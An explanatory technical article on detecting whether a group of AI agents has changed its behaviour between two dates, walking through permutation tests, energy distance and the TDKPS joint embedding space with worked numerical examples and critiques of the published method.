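# Testing whether a group of AI agents has changed its behaviour between two points in time

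## Agents, groups and the question a two-timepoint test answers

A two-timepoint test is a statistical method for deciding whether a group of AI agents behaves differently at a later date than at an earlier one. For example, suppose an operator runs 40 agents, each answering customers' questions for a different company. In March the operator asks every agent the same 100 questions, 25 times each, because the agents rarely word an answer the same way twice. In September the operator asks the same agents the same questions again. Few of the new answers will match the old ones word for word, even if the agents have not changed. The operator needs to know whether the two batches differ by more than this ordinary variation would produce.

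The two timepoints are March and September. The 40 agents are the group, the set of agents the operator wants to draw a conclusion about. Each of the 100 questions is a query, and together they form the query set. Each agent answers each query 25 times at each timepoint, and each of those answers is a replicate.

An agent that runs on a rented large language model (LLM) can start behaving differently even if its operator has changed nothing, so the operator may still have reason to check. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies rent out LLMs, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes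 regularly. Stability varied by provider, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change.

### What counts as an agent

Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the word "agent" for a system whose behaviour can change through its base model, its tools or its environment. Their example has an LLM, a program that collects pages from the internet, and a database that stores them. Its answers may change if someone replaces the LLM, the collecting program breaks, or the content of the internet changes.

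For statistical purposes, they treat an agent as a random mapping from queries to answers. Each query *q* has a probability distribution P(*q*) over answers, and the agent's reply is one draw from it. Asking the same query 25 times gives 25 independent draws from the same P(*q*). On this definition, an agent has changed when P(*q*) has changed for at least some queries.

The definition leaves out the agent's internals because often nobody outside the company that makes the agent can see them. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of thirty agents, found 23 of them fully closed source at the product level. Most relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so even the developer of an agent often controls only part of it. Testers are then left with the agent's inputs and outputs, which researchers call the black-box setting. An operator who finds a change this way still does not know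 its cause, because a new base model and an edited database can look the same from outside.

The agent must also answer each query without memory of earlier ones, because otherwise its 25 draws are not independent. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that their framework would need extending to cover agents with memory.

### Three layers of randomness

The first source of variation is the difference between replicates. Part of this variation is intentional, because the software picks each next word fragment at random, in proportion to probabilities that the model computes. Chauvin and colleagues also describe an unintentional part, in which the probabilities themselves change between identical requests because other customers' requests in the same batch affect the calculation and successive requests may reach different hardware. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the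 variation between answers to one question prediction noise.

Queries are the next layer, which Wang calls data noise. Suppose that one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and that both always answer the same question the same way, so there is no prediction noise. A different 100 questions, equally good, would still have given different totals. The standard deviation of such a total is about 5, so a lead of 2 means very little. For a single model's scores the two layers add up exactly:

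total variance = variance between questions of the model's average score + average variance of its scores within a question

Whether the operator has to account for the second layer depends on the claim. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described in its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and shows that the second carries more uncertainty. Similarly, "the agents answer these 100 questions differently" is a weaker claim than "the agents treat customers differently". Using the same queries at both timepoints rules out the possibility that September's questions were simply harder, but it doesn't make the 100 questions representative of everything customers ask.

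A group adds a third layer of variation because agents differ from one another. Another 40 agents from the same operator would have given somewhat different results. The 40 agents, 100 queries and 25 replicates yield 100,000 answers per timepoint, but for a conclusion about agents of this kind, the sample size is 40. Extra replicates make the estimate for each agent more precise but don't increase the number of agents. The effective sample size may be even smaller if the agents influence one another. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) counts a whole run of interacting agents as one independent unit.

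### The hypothesis, and four ways to change

Imagine picking an agent from the group at random and recording its answers to the query set. Write F(March) for the distribution of what this would produce in March, and F(September) for the same thing in September. The null hypothesis, the assumption of no change that the operator tries to find evidence against, is that the two are equal:

H₀: F(March) = F(September)

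The alternative is that they differ, in any way whatever:

H₁: F(March) ≠ F(September)

Bridgeford and Helm state the group-level question in this form. A small example shows that it is broader than it looks in one respect and narrower in another. Six agents each handle 20 refund requests, and an agent's score is the number it approves, averaged over so many replicates that chance no longer affects it. (Real answers are text, which an evaluator must first turn into points in a joint space, but one number per agent is enough here.) The table gives the March scores and four possible sets of September scores.

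| Agent | March | All move the same way | Spread grows | A few move far | Agents trade places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| D | 11 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| E | 12 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| F | 13 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 7 |
| Group average | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Average distance moved | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If all agents' scores rise, the whole distribution shifts upwards, which is a group-level change. The group also changes if its spread grows, for example if the average approval count stays at 10 but one agent now approves 4 requests and another approves 16. It also changes if E and F change a lot and the rest do not, because the September group then has scores of 18 and 19 that no agent had in March.

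The group does not change when its agents trade scores. The six September scores are the six March scores in a different order, so an agent picked at random is as likely as before to have any given score, and the null hypothesis is true. Yet the agents moved twice as far on average as in any other column. Agent A went from 7 approvals to 13, and customers of the company that uses it would reasonably object to being told that nothing had happened. Settling their objection takes an agent-level test, which compares agent A with its own earlier self. A group-level test that finds no change therefore should not reassure an operator who cares about individual agents.

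The null hypothesis is also very strict. If a provider's update makes every agent use slightly more semicolons, F has changed, and with enough data a test that is sensitive to wording will detect the change, whether or not it matters in practice.

### Deciding by shuffling: the permutation test

Real scores are noisy, so March and September will differ even under the null hypothesis. A permutation test rearranges the data to measure how large a difference chance would produce. *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* gives an example in which two authors have each given a three-page speech. The pages of the first author's speech contain 70, 74 and 72 distinct words, and those of the second author's contain 67, 69 and 71. The averages are 72 and 69, a difference of 3.

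If authorship made no difference to vocabulary, the authors' names on the pages are arbitrary labels, and every way of assigning three pages to each author was equally likely. There are 20 ways to divide six numbers into a first and a second group of three. The first group leads by 3 or more in only two of them: the real division and the one that gives the first author 71, 72 and 74. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

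This p-value counts only the divisions in which the first author leads by at least 3. Someone who had not predicted which author would lead should also count the two divisions in which the second author leads by at least 3, which makes the p-value 4 out of 20, or 0.20. The operator of the 40 agents should also count both directions, because the question was whether the agents had changed, not whether they had become more generous. The example is also too small to give strong evidence, because when both directions count, six different numbers cannot produce a p-value below 2 out of 20 this way.

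Larger data sets allow far too many arrangements to list, so analysts draw a random selection of them. Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, give the usual formula for B random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

The added 1s keep the false-alarm rate from rising above its intended level. What analysts may shuffle depends on the study design. When the same people take part in two conditions, Calignano and colleagues shuffle the condition labels only within each person. The swap test for agents likewise shuffles the labels "March" and "September" only within each agent.

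A test statistic is a number that measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts; in the example it was the difference between two averages. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define the p-value more carefully than most textbooks do, as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis *and every other assumption behind the calculation* were correct. For the operator, those other assumptions include that the agents act independently. A tiny p-value may therefore mean that the agents changed, or that they were copying one another and the calculation was wrong.

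Before looking at the data, the operator picks a cut-off, usually 0.05, and reports a change if the p-value is at or below it. The false-positive rate is how often this procedure, over many uses, reports a change when there is none. With a cut-off of 0.05, it is at most 5% if the test's assumptions hold. This does not mean that a particular reported change has a 5% chance of being false. Similarly, a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, though people often read it that way.

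Power is how often the procedure detects a change when there is one. It depends on the size and kind of the change, the number of agents and the noise. A p-value of 0.30 in September would therefore not show that the agents had stayed the same, because the test may have had too little power to detect a change. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one detects it and the other does not. Two auditors who tested the same changed group, each with fresh data, could therefore easily disagree without either having made a mistake.

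### Why two averages are not enough

Scoring every answer and testing the difference between the March and September averages can miss a change in spread. When the spread grows in the refund example, both averages are 10, so the observed difference is zero, every shuffle gives a difference at least that large, and the p-value is 1. Calignano and colleagues warn that a permutation test on averages has little or no power when two samples differ only in variability.

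Their illustration compares a bell-shaped distribution with a flat one that runs from 0 to 20. Both have an average of 10, but the variances are 4 and 33.3, and in samples of 30 from each, the two estimated curves overlapped by only 46%. A test of averages that detects no difference here is correct, because the averages are equal, but it doesn't test whether the distributions differ in other ways.

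Averages can also hide differences between replicates. NIST reports that a set of LLMs scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results were more consistent on a single table question than on a single logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions than between logic questions. An agent could shift from the table pattern to the logic pattern between March and September without its average changing.

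When the average does change, the operator can't tell from the average alone which agents changed. It rises from 10 to 12 whether all six agents become more generous or only E and F do. In the first case, the operator should look for something all the agents share, such as a base model, and in the second, they should look closely at E and F. In a group of 40, the second case would barely change the average, since two agents that each approve six more requests would raise it by only 0.3.

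## Placing every agent at both timepoints in one space

To compare real agents as easily as the scores in the refund example, an operator must first turn each agent's 2,500 text answers at each timepoint into a point.

Bridgeford and Helm place every agent at both timepoints in one space, which they call the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS). Each agent has one point for March and another for September, and two points lie far apart when the average answers behind them differ a lot. Their group test uses only these points, so it cannot recover any information lost in constructing the space.

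### From answers to points

The construction starts with a text-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of p numbers called its embedding. Developers train such models to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. Bridgeford and Helm used nomic-embed-text-v1.5, for which p is 768.

For each query, they average the embeddings of an agent's R replicates, number by number:

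average for a query = (embedding of answer 1 + … + embedding of answer R) / R

They then stack the averages for all M queries into a matrix with one row per query and p columns. Each agent has one matrix per timepoint. With 100 queries and 768 numbers per embedding, each matrix has 76,800 entries.

To compare two matrices X and Y, they use the Frobenius distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance applied to a long list of numbers:

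D(X, Y) = √( sum over all M × p entries of (entry of X − entry of Y)² )

Suppose there are only two queries, and the embedding model gives one number per answer. Agent A's averages are 0 and 0 in March, and 3 and 4 in September. The distance between A's two matrices is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Agent B's averages are 8 and −6 in March, and 11 and −2 in September, so B has also moved by 5. The full table compares every agent-timepoint pair with every other:

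| | A, March | A, September | B, March | B, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, March | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11.2 |
| A, September | 5 | 0 | 11.2 | 10 |
| B, March | 10 | 11.2 | 0 | 5 |
| B, September | 11.2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

For the operator's 40 agents, the table has 80 rows and 80 columns.

The last step is multidimensional scaling, which finds coordinates that reproduce a table of distances, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between towns. Bridgeford and Helm use the classical version. It squares every distance in the table, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back the overall average, and multiplies the result by −½:

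G = −½ H D² H

D² is the table of squared distances, and multiplying by H on both sides does the averaging and subtracting. The software then computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the coordinates of all the points along one axis. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of those coordinates, so a large eigenvalue means the points are widely spread along that axis.

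In the example, the eigenvalues are 100, 25, 0 and 0, so two axes are enough. Agent A is at (−5, −2.5) in March and (−5, 2.5) in September, and agent B is at (5, −2.5) and (5, 2.5). These coordinates reproduce every distance in the table. The horizontal axis shows the difference between the agents, and the vertical axis shows the change from March to September.

Because the distances are straight-line distances, the result is the same as from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise long lists of numbers along the directions in which they vary most. The joint space therefore adds no information to the averages, but an analyst can plot and compare points with a few coordinates much more easily than lists of 76,800 numbers.

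### Why both timepoints go in together

Separate maps for March and September would hide any shift that all the agents share, because classical scaling centres each map on zero. In the example, A and B were 10 apart in March, so the March map would put A at −5 and B at 5. They were also 10 apart in September, so the September map would look the same, even though both agents had moved by 5.

Separate maps also have arbitrary orientations. Only the distance between A and B matters, so the software could just as correctly put A at 5 and B at −5 in September. Anyone who then overlaid the two maps would wrongly conclude that each agent had moved by 10. With more dimensions, one map can be rotated against the other by any angle.

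Turning and shifting the September map to fit the March map as closely as possible minimises the differences between the two months, so it may remove part of a real change along with the arbitrary rotation. TDKPS avoids this problem because its table includes the distances between March and September, which fix the position of each month's points relative to the other's.

The drawback of a shared space is that an agent's coordinates depend on which other agents and timepoints are in the analysis. The distance of 5 in the table depends only on A's own answers, but the directions of the axes depend on everyone's, so one very unusual agent can turn them. Bridgeford and Helm's agent-level test shuffles one agent's answers between timepoints and places that agent on the map again. They keep the original axes fixed, partly so that an influential agent cannot change the map while they are testing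 that agent.

### How many dimensions to keep

Eighty points can need up to 79 dimensions, most of which would contain little except noise. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*. The estimated points may need more data to stabilise when there are many dimensions, whereas they stabilise quickly with few but may represent the real differences badly.

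Bridgeford and Helm choose the number of dimensions with profile likelihood, a rule that Zhu and Ghodsi published in 2006. The software lists the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and tries each place to cut the list. For each cut, it fits one bell curve to the values above and another to the values below, with different centres but the same width, and measures how well the two curves fit the list. The analyst keeps the dimensions above the best cut. If the eigenvalues were 100, 90, 8, 6 and 5, the best cut would come after 90, leaving two dimensions. Bridgeford and Helm tried their tests on simulated members of Congress, for which the rule gave three dimensions.

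The rule can discard the change that the operator wants to find. Applied to the small example's eigenvalues of 100, 25, 0 and 0, it keeps only one dimension, because 25 is much closer to 0 than to 100. Agent A is then at −5 in both months and agent B at 5 in both months, so neither appears to have moved. Four eigenvalues are too few for a rule like this, but the same thing can happen with 80. Stable differences between agents count towards an eigenvalue as much as changes over time do, so a modest change in a very varied group can lie mostly along an axis that the analyst drops. Repeating the analysis with a few more dimensions is an easy way to check.

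Bridgeford and Helm's method for computing the joint space also doesn't quite match their definition of it. They define the space as the points that minimise raw stress, the sum of the squared differences between the distances on the map and those in the table, but they compute it with classical scaling. Classical scaling brings this sum to zero if it keeps enough dimensions, but if it keeps fewer, it may not find the points with the lowest raw stress. In one dimension, minimising raw stress in the small example would leave each agent's two points 2.5 apart, whereas classical scaling merges them.

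### From one timepoint to error bounds

TDKPS extends the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS), a method for comparing models at a single timepoint. Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues introduced DKPS in *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (2024). DKPS follows the same steps as TDKPS, but each model has only one point.

Bridgeford and Helm leave the distances unscaled, while Browder, Duh and colleagues (2026), in *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models*, divide them by the number of queries. The choice doesn't affect a permutation test within one analysis, because scaling changes every distance by the same factor. It does affect comparisons of raw distances from query sets of different sizes, because adding more queries of the same kind makes all unscaled distances larger.

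The points are estimates, because each agent's average answer is estimated from only 25 replicates. Acharyya and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for a fixed set of models and queries, the estimated distances between points approach the true distances as the number of replicates grows. The result applies to a subsequence of replicate counts and to points that minimise raw stress. The positions are correct only up to a rotation, reflection or shift of the whole map, which leaves the distances unchanged.

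They also let the number of queries grow. In that case they require, for every model,

(variance of the model's embedded answers, averaged over queries) / R → 0

where the variance for a query is the sum of the variances of the p numbers in the embedding. Real models produce answers of limited length, so this variance can't grow forever, and the condition holds as long as R keeps increasing. The same condition is enough if the number of models grows as well.

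This result divides distances by M and assumes that the true distances approach fixed values as researchers add queries. But if the embeddings have limited size, the undivided distance grows no faster than √M, so dividing by M shrinks every distance to zero, even between models that behave very differently. Dividing by √M avoids this, and the variance condition still works.

Acharyya and colleagues themselves describe consistency, the property they proved, as the least one could ask for. It offers no help to an operator who wants to know how far off the points are with 25 replicates. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, address that question. They first released the paper in November 2025, and it covers classical scaling with distances divided by √M. For N models, they show that after the best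 rotation the error in the whole set of points is at most

K × ( a × N/√(MR) + Γ/R )

with a probability of at least 1 − 13e^(−cN). Γ is an upper limit on the variance of the embedded answers to any query, and a and c are constants. K depends on the number of dimensions and on the eigenvalues of the true map. It is smaller when there is a lot of real variation between models along every axis, including the weakest.

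More replicates reduce both terms in the bracket. More queries reduce only N/√(MR), because Γ/R does not contain M. Even if an agent has not changed, its two averages for a query differ by chance, and the expected squared difference is 2 × variance / R. Averaging over more queries estimates that figure more precisely but doesn't reduce it. An unchanged agent therefore appears to have moved, so the operator still needs the permutation test.

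Adding agents increases N/√(MR). If K stays below some limit and the number of queries is fixed, the bound shrinks to zero only if the number of replicates grows faster than N². But K may also shrink as N grows. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues show that the real variation along each axis grows in proportion to N when the models fall into a few behavioural types and each type keeps a fixed share of the total. This might describe a group of agents fine-tuned from a handful of base models. The 2024 experiments used a language model with different background statements and an image generator with different artistic styles. In these experiments, adding models reduced the error more than adding replicates did.

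The bound gives the operator little more than a sense of scale. If each of the 40 agents counts as two models, one for March and one for September, then N is 80. Since √(MR) is √(100 × 25) = 50, N/√(MR) is 1.6, which is not small. Whether this matters depends on constants that the operator cannot know.

The experiments in the 2026 paper do not settle this. In the simulations, the estimation error stayed below the bound in all 100 runs at every size, but the researchers had set the unknown constant to 0.0005 themselves. The largest simulated set had 25 models answering two queries, with about 1,400 replicates of each, and the average error was 0.149 against a bound of 0.376. The researchers also tested Google's Gemma 2 with up to 35 models and two queries. At 35 models the error was 0.0064, below the bound of 0.0101, but these models had only four distinct behaviours. Forty agents that each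 serve a different company may be much more varied.

The theorem also covers only one timepoint. Treating each agent-timepoint pair as a separate model seems a reasonable way to extend it, as long as the replicates are independent, but Bridgeford and Helm leave the theory of their tests to future work.

### What averaging removes

All of these guarantees concern an agent's average answer to each query. Suppose a customer asks to return a pair of shoes after 40 days, and the embedding of the agent's answer is a single number: 0 for a refusal, 5 for half the money back and 10 for a full refund. In March the agent always offers half the money back. In September it refuses half the time and gives a full refund the rest of the time. Customers would notice the difference, but the true average is 5 in both months, so the agent's true point does not move.

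This limits what Bridgeford and Helm's group test can show. They state its null hypothesis in terms of the distribution of the agents' responses, and they say the test can detect any distributional difference. That is fair for changes in how the points are distributed across agents, such as the growing spread in the refund example, but not for changes in how one agent's answers are distributed around their average. If every agent in a group became erratic in the way the shoe-returns agent did, the stated null hypothesis would be false, but every true point could stay where it was.

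In practice, the averages would still show a little of the change. The September answers have a standard deviation of 5, so the average of 25 of them has a standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1. In a group of such agents, the September points would therefore scatter a little around their true positions, while the March points would not. With enough agents, the test might detect this extra scatter. More replicates would make it harder to detect, because with 100 replicates the standard deviation falls to 0.5.

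One remedy is to compare whole sets of answers before placing the agents on the map. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, define the distance between two models as

d(f, f′) = √( average over queries of d_P(answers of f, answers of f′)² )

where d_P measures the difference between two distributions of answers, not just between their averages. One of the measures they suggest is based on the energy distance, which the group test applies to agents' points. For the question about the shoes, the difference between the averages is 0, but the energy distance between the March and September answers is 5. Multidimensional scaling works with distances of this kind too. Helm and colleagues use them to sort models into classes at a single timepoint, though, so it remains to be seen how well they would work in a swap test with 25 noisy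 replicates.

Another option is to keep the replicates as separate points. Browder and colleagues used a model to translate 1,000 English sentences into Zulu. They made one set by running it ten times and taking the top translation each time, and another by taking the ten highest-ranked translations from a single run. Measured against human translations, the two sets had similar bias, but the ranked translations varied more. To compare equal amounts of data, they treated the ten translations in each set as ten separate models. The extra variation showed up on the map, but it would have been lost if they had averaged each set into one point.

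An operator who did the same with agents would have 25 points per agent per timepoint, and a swap test would have to move all of an agent's points together.

### How much depends on the embedding model

Information can also be lost before any averaging, when the embedding model turns text into numbers. If two different answers get the same embedding, no later step can tell them apart. Helm and colleagues show that, in their classification task, if every answer has its own embedding, a classifier can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate with enough models and queries. Otherwise, they guarantee only that it can do better than chance.

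They note that current embedding models rarely give two texts the same embedding, but different embeddings can still be close together. The embeddings of "We will refund you" and "We will not refund you" could be so close that the noise between replicates hides the difference, while a change in tone that no customer cares about could move an agent a long way.

Bridgeford and Helm checked whether their group results depended on the embedding model by repeating the analysis of the Congress data with four open-source models, whose embeddings range in length from 384 to 1,024 numbers. They embedded the same answers to the public health queries with each model and recalculated the group statistic for all 13 pairs of consecutive timepoints. They then compared the results using rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists put their items in the same order. The correlation was between 0.992 and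 0.998 for every pair of embedding models. They conclude that the choice among these models hardly affects the pattern of shifts over time.

If each list has 13 different values, the highest possible rank correlation below 1 is 0.9945, which results from swapping two neighbouring ranks. Most of the reported correlations fall between 0.9945 and 1, so the lists must have had more than 13 values. Presumably they combined the results for Republicans, Democrats and all agents. If so, part of the agreement may come from one group having larger statistics than another throughout the period, rather than from agreement about when behaviour changed.

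Even taken at face value, the check only compares how embedding models rank the 13 periods. Two models could produce the same ranking while one gave p-values below 0.05 for ten periods and the other for three. Bridgeford and Helm do not report whether the test's decisions matched across embedding models. They also used one set of queries and generated all the answers with one base model, so the result may not carry over to agents that write code or fill in forms.

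Agreement between embedding models does not show that any of them is right. All four could place a refusal too close to an acceptance and so miss the same change. To check for this, an evaluator would have to make a known change, such as reversing the refund policy of ten agents, and see whether the test detects it with each embedding model.

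## The group test, step by step: the statistic and the swapping of timepoints

In the joint space, the operator has two sets of 40 points, one for March and one for September. To test whether the sets differ, Bridgeford and Helm first calculate a number that measures how far apart the sets are. They then swap the labels "March" and "September" within randomly chosen agents to see how large that number gets when the dates make no difference.

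The examples below are illustrations, not published results. They place six agents on a line so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

### Energy distance

The number is an energy distance, a measure that Székely and Rizzo introduced in 2004 and that Baringhaus and Franz arrived at independently in the same year. For two probability distributions P and Q, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, give the definition

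energy distance = 2 E‖Z − W‖ − E‖Z − Z′‖ − E‖W − W′‖

Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, W and W′ are independent draws from Q, ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, and E is the average over many draws. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. If they differ in any way, the result is positive, provided the average distances are finite.

With real agents they replace the averages over draws with averages over the agents' points:

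δ = 2 × (average distance from one agent's March point to a different agent's September point) − (average distance between different agents' March points) − (average distance between different agents' September points)

Each average runs over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. Suppose six agents are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in March, and all have moved by +1 by September. On average, a March point and another agent's September point are 1 apart, and two agents' points from the same month are 0.233 apart. So δ = 2 × 1 − 0.233 − 0.233 = 1.533.

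Machine-learning researchers more often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two points are:

MMD² = E k(Z, Z′) + E k(W, W′) − 2 E k(Z, W)

The signs are reversed because a kernel measures similarity instead of distance. Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that the energy distance is twice MMD² for any kernel that generates the distance. One such kernel is k(z, z′) = ½(‖z − z₀‖ + ‖z′ − z₀‖ − ‖z − z′‖), where z₀ is any fixed point. Results about MMD tests therefore also apply to the energy distance. The energy distance is one member of a large family, and Sejdinovic and colleagues find that other members can give more sensitive tests. An analyst can produce some of these other members by raising every distance to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of 2, the formula reduces to twice the squared distance between the two averages,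 so differences in spread no longer affect the result.

### Leaving out each agent's own move

The average distance between months leaves out the distance from each agent's March point to its own September point. An agent usually stays fairly close to where it was, so including these distances would lower the average and make the months look more alike than they are. The definition of the energy distance requires independent points, and points from different agents are independent if the agents are. δ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the energy distance, even though each agent's two points depend on each other.

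*Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes the same omission for MMD with two independent samples. In that setting, the omission leaves the estimate unbiased but raises its variance very slightly and makes it depend on the arbitrary order in which the analyst lists the samples. For agents, the order is meaningful because it pairs each September point with its March point.

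An energy distance is never negative, but δ can be. The clearest case is a group whose agents trade places, so that the September points are the March points in a different order. Write W for the average distance between two different agents in the same month and m for the average distance that an agent moved. Both months contain the same points, so all n² distances between months, own distances included, add up to n(n − 1)W. Taking away the n own distances removes nm, and the average of the rest is W − m/(n − 1). Therefore

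δ = 2(W − m/(n − 1)) − W − W = −2m/(n − 1)

When the six refund agents traded scores, their scores changed by 4 approvals on average, so δ is −1.6. With the same average change, δ would be −0.21 in a group of 40 and −0.02 in a group of 400. The statistic approaches zero as the group grows, as it should in a test of the group.

### Swapping the labels

For each shuffle, the software swaps each agent's two labels independently with probability 1/2, then recalculates δ. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B), where B is the number of random shuffles and count is the number of those shuffles with |δ| at least as large as the observed |δ|.

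Bridgeford and Helm use 1,000 shuffles in their simulations. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains that the formula works because, under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement is of the same kind as the shuffled ones, so it is no more likely than any of them to give the largest statistic.

The software can reuse the same joint space for every shuffle, because a swap only changes which of an agent's two points counts as its March point. All 80 points and the distances between them stay the same. If the operator swapped the agent's underlying answers and rebuilt the space, two rows and two columns of the distance table would switch places, but the eigenvalues would not change, and the result would be the same map with two labels exchanged. The agent-level test cannot reuse the space this way, because it mixes replicates from the two dates, which creates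 new averages.

The calculation gets simpler still if δ is written pair by pair. For agents i and j, with March points x and September points y, let

h(i, j) = ‖x_i − y_j‖ + ‖x_j − y_i‖ − ‖x_i − x_j‖ − ‖y_i − y_j‖

Then δ is the average of h over all pairs. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) writes MMD in the same pairwise way when the two samples are equally large. Swapping agent i's labels exchanges x_i and y_i, so the positive terms in h(i, j) trade places with the negative ones. This changes the sign of h(i, j) but not its size. Swapping both agents' labels changes the sign twice, which leaves h(i, j) unchanged.

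*Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) proves this equivalence between random signs and random swaps for a related test, and *Compress Then Test* (2023) uses the same principle to generate shuffles for MMD. Forty agents form 780 pairs, so the software can compute 780 values once and then only flip signs.

δ also averages exactly 0 over all possible relabellings, because each pair counts positively in half of them and negatively in the other half. A large positive δ means that the agents' moves line up with one another better than coin tosses would make them. When the agents' positions lie on a line, each agent travels a stretch of that line between March and September, and each pair contributes twice the length of the overlap between its two stretches. The contribution is positive if both agents travelled in the same direction and negative if they travelled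 in opposite directions. A pair whose stretches do not overlap contributes nothing.

### The smallest p-value a small group can give

With n agents, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that every permutation test has a lowest possible p-value because the real arrangement counts as one of the permutations. In the swap test, swapping every agent gives the same δ as swapping none, so the real arrangement always ties with at least one other, and the smallest exact p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

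With five agents, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so an exact test cannot reach 0.05 however large the change. The minimum falls to 0.031 with six agents, 0.008 with eight, and 0.001 with eleven. If the test uses only 1,000 random shuffles, the estimated p-value for five agents might fall just under 0.05 by chance, but more shuffles would bring it back up.

Getting down to that minimum also takes the right kind of change. Applied to the refund example, with all 64 relabellings listed, the test gives these results:

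| Change from March to September | δ | p with absolute values, as published | p counting only large positive δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move the same way | 0.53 | 8/64 = 0.13 | 4/64 = 0.06 |
| Spread grows | 0.27 | 32/64 = 0.50 | 16/64 = 0.25 |
| A few move far | 0.67 | 64/64 = 1 | 32/64 = 0.50 |
| Agents trade places | −1.60 | 20/64 = 0.31 | 64/64 = 1 |

None of the changes is significant at the 0.05 level, even though every agent in the first row approves two more refunds than before. When only E and F change, the result depends only on whether the coins for those two agents land the same way, which happens half the time.

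The last row shows a weakness in the published version. The largest |δ| in the table is in the only row where the group has not changed. Energy distance itself is never negative, though its estimate can be. Bridgeford and Helm take absolute values because they say energy distance can be positive or negative. But a strongly negative δ means that the two sets of points match unusually well, which is hardly evidence that the group has changed.

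Counting only the shuffles whose δ is at least as large as the real one would be better, and it would not raise the false-positive rate. Putting the own distances back in would have the same effect. They don't change under swaps, so they add the same constant to every δ, and that constant is just large enough to keep every δ from being negative.

### When pairing helps, and what to pair

Now place the six agents at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and let all of them move by +3. Only neighbours' stretches overlap, by a length of 1, so five pairs contribute 2 each and δ is 2/3. After a relabelling, two neighbours still contribute +2 if the software swapped both or neither, and −2 if it swapped just one of them. The 64 relabellings give these values:

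| δ | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/15 | −2/15 | −2/5 | −2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of relabellings | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The statistic is 2/3 only if the software swaps all the agents or none of them, and −2/3 only if it swaps every second agent. The p-value is therefore 4/64 (0.0625) with absolute values and 2/64 (0.031) without them. Whether the operator reports a change depends on this choice.

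An unpaired t test, which treats the September scores as if they came from six different agents, gives a p-value of about 0.2. The averages are 5 and 8, but the scores within each month have a standard deviation of 3.7, so a difference of 3 could easily come from the choice of agents. Pairing avoids this problem by comparing each agent with itself. It helps most when agents differ a lot from one another and those differences persist over time.

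Dependence within pairs can make a change easier to detect. Ditzhaus and Gaigall (2020), in *Testing marginal homogeneity in Hilbert spaces with applications to stock market returns*, generated 20 pairs of random curves in which the second curve swung twice as widely as the first. Their test, which resamples whole pairs, detected the difference in 23% of runs when the two curves in a pair were independent, and in 51% when the dependence between them was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

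Bugni, Bunting and Ren (2024), in *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data*, looked at shuffles that ignore the pairing. In simulated data with two dates and a stable difference between units, these shuffles produced false positives about 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test this conservative will also miss real changes.

Even with a paired shuffle, the test can miss a change that all the agents share. Suppose the agents at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 all move by +0.5. No two stretches overlap, so every pair of agents contributes 0, and δ is 0 for the real labels and for all 63 other relabellings. The p-value is therefore 1, even though six agents would be very unlikely to move in the same direction by the same amount if nothing had happened.

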